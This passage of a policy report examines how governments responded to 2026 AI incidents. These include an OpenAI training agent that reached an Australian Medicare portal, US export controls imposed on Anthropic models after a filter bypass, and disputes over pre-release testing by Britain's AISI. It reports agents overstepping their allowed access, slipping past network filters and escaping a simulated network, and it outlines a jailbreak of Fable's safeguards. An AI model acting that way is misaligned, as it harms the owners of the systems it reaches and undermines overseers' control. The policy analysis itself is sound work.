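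Kwon told the committee that OpenAI's response was "not good enough" and that it had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". He promised OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated. It would also review testing by its agents as far back as November 2025 and monitor the training of new models more closely, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) adds that staff could now stop training if a model used the internet in a way it was not supposed to. Kwon also said OpenAI would support a legal duty to report such incidents.

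By then OpenAI had announced tighter network restrictions, help for the four affected bodies, money for Australian cyber defences and a local task force with independent experts. The help and the task force are commitments to Australia. The restrictions, monitoring and notification rules apply wherever OpenAI runs its agents.

### How much of this did Australia cause?

Australia clearly caused the spending and the task force, since OpenAI would have had no reason to offer them otherwise. It probably also influenced the notification rule, because the rule addresses the complaint that Albanese and the committee made most often, and Kwon presented it as a lesson from the Australian case.

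Australia has a much weaker claim to have prompted the containment measures. OpenAI had been searching its old records since the Hugging Face attack, before any Australian official knew of the breach. In early August it had also promised to review its handling of outside tests, after agents overstepped in trials at Britain's AISI. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a network filter. OpenAI then stopped training and other work that involved tools for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Earlier that month, US Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI would therefore have had strong reasons to tighten its controls even without the Medicare breach.

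The Australian case could still have made OpenAI act sooner or do more. Executives can treat an attack on another technology company as an engineering problem more easily than they can treat a foreign prime minister's complaint that way. Proving this influence would take evidence from inside OpenAI, such as records of when and why it approved each control.

### Why nobody faced charges

The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, although a human hacker who copied files from a government server could expect one. HeadTopics, a news aggregator, reported that the agent had broken no current law, but the police answer does not establish that, and no prosecutor or court had tested the question.

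A prosecution would have been difficult in any case. Offences of unauthorised access generally depend on what a person knew and intended, and OpenAI's staff appear to have intended only that the agent answer a question about skin medicines. The agent chose how to do so, and it cannot stand trial. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

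The government asked its own officials to look for such gaps. On the day Albanese disclosed the breach, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published the *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review of reporting duties, the obligations of AI companies and the adequacy of existing offences. On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but did not publish its findings. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

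One recommendation is that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes the proposal, under which a company would commit the crime if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove a guilty mind. The court would instead examine the company's precautions, such as whether it had limited the agent's network access and whether anyone was watching the logs and could stop the run. OpenAI would have had trouble showing that anyone was watching the logs, since it took nearly two months to notice what its agent had done.

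### The planned Australian AI Standards

Also on 10 November, the government announced that it would legislate for frontier developers through what it calls the Australian AI Standards. It has not published a bill. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an Australian law firm's summary, lists six duties. A company would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
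- identify and manage serious risks from its models;
- allow independent evaluation of the models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. The government has not said how it will define a frontier company, what counts as an incident, how fast "rapidly" is, how large the penalties will be or when the duties will begin. The review recommended only that ministers "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that quotes it. The ministers went further in their announcement by making notification one of the six duties.

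The plan applies to frontier companies that "wish to operate in Australia". If selling ChatGPT or Claude there counts as operating, it would cover most of the leading US developers. The duty on security controls would then also apply in their US laboratories, including to work on models they never plan to sell. That would make it broader than South Korea's AI Basic Act or Japan's planned rules. It would fit the Medicare case, in which the product on sale in Australia was not the one that did the damage. A developer with no Australian business would probably fall outside the Standards, so the proposed criminal offence would matter more against it.

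Broad wording won't give Australian inspectors access to a Californian laboratory. The parliamentary committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October recommending that independent experts work inside leading AI companies and report safety findings and incidents. In its final report, released at the end of November with 46 recommendations, the committee called for these experts to have "employee-like access", according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). For companies that train their models outside Australia, the committee suggests that the international network of AI safety institutes could do the work. Australia would then rely on British or American testers, and on what their governments were willing to share. Australia would have more power over training done within its borders, because the committee wants companies to give security agencies early access to new models in return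 for permission to train there.

The hardest drafting question may be how to treat a company that reports its own misconduct. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it, and a company that expects a report to lead to a large fine has a reason to search its logs less carefully. Australia's "limited use" protections already restrict how officials can use some information that companies give them about cyber incidents, and the committee wants to extend them to AI companies. Under this proposal, a regulator could not use a compulsory report to impose a penalty, but it could investigate independently and punish what it found.

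Where nearly all the evidence is in the developer's own logs, this protection could let the company escape punishment for a serious failure by reporting it, because an independent investigator may find little that the report did not already contain. A short reporting deadline with a heavy penalty for missing it would reduce the problem, since only companies that reported promptly would be protected. The rapid review called for the government to explore protections of this kind, but the government's announcement of the Standards did not mention them.

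The Medicare case also supports Nuala Polo's worry about Britain's planned reporting rules, because a duty to report that applied only to victims would have produced no report until OpenAI sent its email.

### A product's output and a developer's own agents

Grok's images appeared in public replies where anyone could see them. The people shown in them could complain, and a regulator could test X's fix by typing a request to Grok. The evidence of the Medicare breach was in OpenAI's records and on a server whose owner had not noticed the breach. Governments can therefore investigate harmful output without much help from the company, but to investigate an agent's conduct in training, they depend on the company's willingness to search and report.

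Blocking the service would also have achieved less in the Medicare case. Blocking Grok protected people inside Indonesia from new images, at least those who didn't use a virtual private network. Blocking ChatGPT in Australia would have punished OpenAI without protecting any Australian server, because the agent was not working for Australian customers and reached the portal over the ordinary internet.

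A remedy for an agent's behaviour is also harder to limit to one country. OpenAI could easily forbid its agents to contact Australian government addresses and change nothing else. But at the Institute of Health and Welfare the agents used third-party browsing and download services, so a list of forbidden addresses on OpenAI's own network might not have stopped them. Restricting internet access for every training run, and monitoring how the agents use it, protects other countries as well as Australia with the same effort. Pressure over the Medicare breach was therefore more likely to change safety practice than pressure over the Grok images, which X could filter by location.

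### Late, and perhaps short-lived

Both investigations began after the harm was done. Grok had made images for about three weeks before X stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and no regulator can recall the copies. If the Medicare agent had deleted records instead of reading them, Services Australia would have learned the cause about three months after the deletion.

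The pressure can also fade quickly. Malaysia lifted its block within 12 days and Indonesia within 22. Albanese described the direct effects of the Medicare breach as minor, and his government still wants American AI companies to invest in Australia. OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty. A developer that apologises well, pays for a task force and waits for media attention to fade may never have to make an expensive change.

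Acting late does less damage when the first incident is small. No one has found that the Medicare breach exposed patient records, but Australian officials learned from it that a developer could lose track of an agent for weeks and that their own inbox was a weak point. They now have a chance to fix both before a worse incident, but whether they do depends on political attention lasting long enough to produce a law. The government plans to introduce its AI safety legislation in 2027, and the committee, which includes opposition members, has asked for a permanent successor that could keep pressing for it.

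## The US government's control over what its companies share abroad

Australia can rely on British or American testers only if Washington lets US companies share their models with those testers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving its two newest models to any foreigner. In September the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from AISI. A foreign regulator may therefore not receive a model even if the company is willing to share it and the regulator has a capable testing team.

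### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong filters against misuse, while Mythos 5, with fewer filters, went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way round Fable's filters and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the US Treasury Secretary, and the government acted within about a day.

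Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes it as requiring a licence before Anthropic could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Under US export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation not incorporated there. The letter therefore covered a bank in Paris, a Canadian student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign engineers. Read literally, it also covered AISI, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

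Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, although the letter did not tell it to cut off Americans. The order took effect at once, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Wilful breaches of US export law can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Anthropic thought the order unjustified. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration said Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns. Six weeks later, Rasser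 still found it unclear whether any third party had checked Amazon's claim.

### A doubtful legal basis

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a transaction its competitors can still make without one. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds in the letter. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered citizens of every country,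 including US allies.

Someone who types a question into a chatbot may not have received an export at all. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to Fable is probably not a release, because the user never sees the model's weights or code. The department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

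The government's best reply is that access to a model might count as release if distillation amounts to copying the technology. In distillation, a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But for ordinary software, export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

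Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Members of the House of Representatives had already questioned the controls' legal basis in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after the lawsuit, but in late July Rasser still described the law as unsettled. The weakness of the legal basis does little to help a foreign regulator, because Anthropic complied first and argued afterwards, and a tester who needs a model before its launch can't wait for a court either.

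### How the shutdown ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's own foreign staff and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The department removed the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic was still asking for permission to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign partners. AISI had the model by late July, when its agents escaped from a simulated network.

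Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give the US government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, provide staff and computing power for official tests, and warn it promptly of serious bypasses. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

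The filter was a change in safety practice because it applied to users in every country. It may have made little difference to safety if Anthropic was right that other models could do the same things. Still, no regulator in London, Seoul or Tokyo could have withheld a model from Anthropic's American customers until the company agreed to terms.

The Australian committee wants independent experts to work inside AI companies, but under a similar letter, an Australian expert in Anthropic's San Francisco office would count as a foreign person and need a licence to use the model. An order worded like Lutnick's could also stop Google's own non-American researchers in London from working on its models, so Washington would have more to lose by using such an order against Google than against Anthropic.

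### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an order that promised a gentler arrangement. He had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The third section of the signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process.

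1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models reach it. The order calls these "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners".
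4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft allowed 90 days of government access, while some in the industry wanted 14. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a compulsory licence for releasing models. Lutnick's letter didn't formally contradict that, because he relied on export law, but Anthropic still faced a licence requirement.

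The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes an American proposal that criticises the process. The NSA both helps to set the threshold and judges which models pass it, with no outside check, and nobody has published criteria for a trusted partner. The lack of criteria matters most abroad, because the order doesn't mention foreign governments and AISI can't know whether it qualifies or how to apply.

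The 30 days could also use up the time a foreign tester needs. If a developer finished a model 40 days before its planned launch and gave the US government the full period first, AISI would have at most ten days. If the developer finished 30 days before launch, AISI would have none, even though nobody had refused it access.

The new arrangements affected OpenAI within weeks. At the government's request, it limited the release of its next models on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It described this as a short-term step, and Axios reported that the company had called the government's reviews unsustainable. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, interpreted the order and the letter together as a warning that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded".

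### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

AISI was used to seeing Anthropic's models early. In April it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it wrote that only some American organisations had access, and that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad.

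The Financial Times reported on 10 September that AISI had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, and that British officials feared American companies were turning protectionist. Its account of their concern came from unnamed people familiar with the matter (Ticong 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had no access to Mythos 5.1 and began testing the older Mythos 5 that day after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

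AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, then confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint quotes his view that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". The Cabinet Office also cited the Astra test in a statement carried by AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

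On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Two days earlier the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior administration official told Politico that Washington wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official justified the request by saying that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

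The accounts of the request and the reason for it come from anonymous sources. A British official, also anonymous, confirmed the report to Bloomberg, so sources in two governments say that Washington made the request. It is not known when the request was made or whether it explains the decision on Mythos 5.1. The official's claim about a standing policy is also hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra, unless American agencies had finished with that model first. Business Standard, which carried Bloomberg's story, treated the request as a change of policy.

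Narayan, the British AI minister, announced on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Cavanaugh and Camilleri counted this as the return of AISI's access, but Narayan's statement, reported by Reuters in The Indian Express, is less conclusive. He did not list all the models or mention Mythos 5.1, and he named a Google model, although the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. Asked about access more generally, he said that after conversations with the Americans he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation.

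In early December this was still the clearest public account of AISI's position. Neither government had published an agreement on how long an American review may last or what happens when the next model is ready. Andy Burnham was still offering developers AISI's help on 30 November, so he evidently expected the testing to continue.

### A small and unsettled American tester

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had a difficult year while Washington was claiming the right to test first. Its new director lost the job within days of starting in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since then, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The centre also stopped publishing its findings, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

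In the autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear political staff could soften or suppress the centre's results. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

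It has little money now. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026) gives $15 million and calls even that too small for systematic testing. The NSA and other agencies can do some of the work, and they know about threats that AISI may not know about. But if a company had to wait for an understaffed American team before it could call in a larger British one, testing would be slower or less thorough overall.

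### Closing the channel or going first

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute wrote that any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. From that point of view, a network of foreign institutes that test American models before release looks like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The September request supports him in one respect, since officials had needed an export control order to cut off foreigners in June but apparently needed only a request three months later.

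The official quoted by Politico described a more limited arrangement, in which American agencies patch the country's most important systems before anyone else receives a model that could be used to attack them. This reason is plausible because Mythos-class models can find previously unknown flaws. AISI received Astra before its release, and was testing new models again less than three weeks after the reported request. CAISI and AISI had also tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in July.

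The US government has its own reasons to keep AISI involved. British testers do work that the American centre can't afford to do, and they publish results when it does not. Other governments benefit too. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* argues that they do not want to depend on companies' own claims or classified American assessments. If AISI permanently lost access, US officials would lose a free second opinion on American models.

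The events of 2026 fit the narrower explanation better than McBride's. Even if the narrower one is right, AISI has limited protection, because a government that insists on going first decides when it has finished. Politics may also influence that decision. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. Sexton asks whether the government would have reacted the same way to a report about GPT-5.5. If not, a British tester's access to a model could depend on whether the Pentagon is in a dispute with its developer.

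### Tariffs and digital rules

American critics of Britain sometimes link its access to models to its internet regulation. After the Mythos 5.1 report, the lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship". Byrne was speaking for himself, but President Trump had made a similar link in August 2025, when he threatened "substantial additional Tariffs" and limits on exports of American technology and chips against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory.

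Such threats involve far larger sums than the penalties in AI laws. If a country sells the United States goods worth 50 billion dollars a year, raising the tariff by ten percentage points would add as much as 5 billion dollars a year in duties. South Korea's trade minister could easily persuade colleagues that collecting a 20,000-dollar fine isn't worth the risk.

South Korea has made the most explicit promise. In the November 2025 joint fact sheet on their trade deal, the two governments undertook to ensure that US companies "are not discriminated against and do not face unnecessary barriers" in laws and policies on "digital services". The examples given are network fees and online platform rules, not AI, but the term is broad enough for a US negotiator to raise the AI Basic Act. The Act's duty to name a domestic representative would be an obvious target, because it applies only to companies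 without a base in Korea.

In May 2025 the British and American governments made a non-binding agreement to negotiate an "ambitious set of digital trade provisions". That September they signed a technology agreement that included cooperation between AISI and CAISI. Newspapers reported in December 2025 that the US government had suspended the technology agreement, partly because it was frustrated with Britain's digital services tax and food standards. The two institutes kept working together, as the Kimi K3 test shows.

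The clause most relevant to model testing is in a digital trade agreement between Japan and the United States that took effect in 2020. Neither country may demand "access to" the source code of software, or algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition of selling it there. Regulators can still require the code for a specific investigation or inspection. Japan could therefore ask to test a model through its normal interface, as testers usually do, but requiring every developer to hand over its training code before launch would probably break the agreement. The clause does not specify whether a model's weights, which are numbers rather than written instructions, count as source code.

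Trade pressure has changed a digital policy at least once. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. There is much less evidence that trade pressure has changed AI safety rules. South Korea's grace period on fines helps American developers, but it also covers Korean companies, which had complaints of their own. When Trump threatened to raise tariffs on Korean goods in January 2026, four days after the AI Basic Act took effect, he blamed the National Assembly's failure to approve the trade deal. South Korea has since added another rule requiring foreign platforms to appoint a local representative, and Japan is moving towards penalties.

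Britain's missing AI bill is the most plausible case of American pressure delaying a safety rule. Even there, the evidence is Chi Onwurah's warning about ministers' motives, which doesn't involve any clause in a trade agreement. None of the three governments has publicly attributed a change in an AI safety rule to trade pressure. But a minister who expects an American complaint can drop a proposal before Washington hears of it, and outsiders would struggle to find out.

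### Seoul and London look for alternatives

South Korea reacted to the June directive as both a tester and a customer. Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads its AI Safety Institute, said in July that the restrictions had unsettled his counterparts in other countries. Yoo (2026) reports in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* that delegates at a meeting in Seoul wanted the US government to share relevant information before taking similar steps again.

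On 31 August, Ha Jung-woo, the new head of policy at the president's AI council, warned that controls on the best models could return at any time and argued that Korea had to remain able to build its own. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, also reports doubts about the existing national project, including whether its models can compete with the leading ones. Ha wanted to review whether it was still viable. By October the science minister was telling MPs about plans for a new frontier project.

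Four days after the directive, a British minister told the House of Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in sovereign AI, according to Westminster Brief. Of this, £500 million is for British AI companies and £1.1 billion is for hardware. Companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK have announced plans to help design what they call the country's first fully sovereign frontier model, RUSI reports. Oxford researchers told Parliament in July that Britain could not count on access to the leading models, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*.

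A British-made model would protect hospitals, banks and ministries from suddenly losing a service. It would be less useful to AISI, because testing it would not show what Mythos can do. The British government wants to test Mythos because criminals might use it, or a model like it, against British networks. A British-made model would still give officials practice in overseeing a frontier developer, and perhaps something to offer the Americans in exchange for access.

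Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey consider direct competition with the United States and China almost impossible. They recommend running frontier models on computers in Britain to protect against a "foreign kill switch", and listing the loss of access in national risk registers. They also want governments to guarantee each other access, so that Britain does not rely on commercial contracts alone. A guarantee between governments would help AISI more than a British model would, since Anthropic could not lawfully honour a contract that required it to break an American export order.

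Rasser proposes an American version of the same idea. Congress would create a security review agency for AI, with legal powers designed for emergencies, and the agency would eventually recognise allied countries' reviews. AISI's tests could then count towards an American decision, and companies would have a reason to share models with AISI and the American agency at once. The plan would need an act of Congress and a president willing to treat an ally's findings as equal to those of his own agencies. When Burnham proposed a single set of global AI principles in New York in September, Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".
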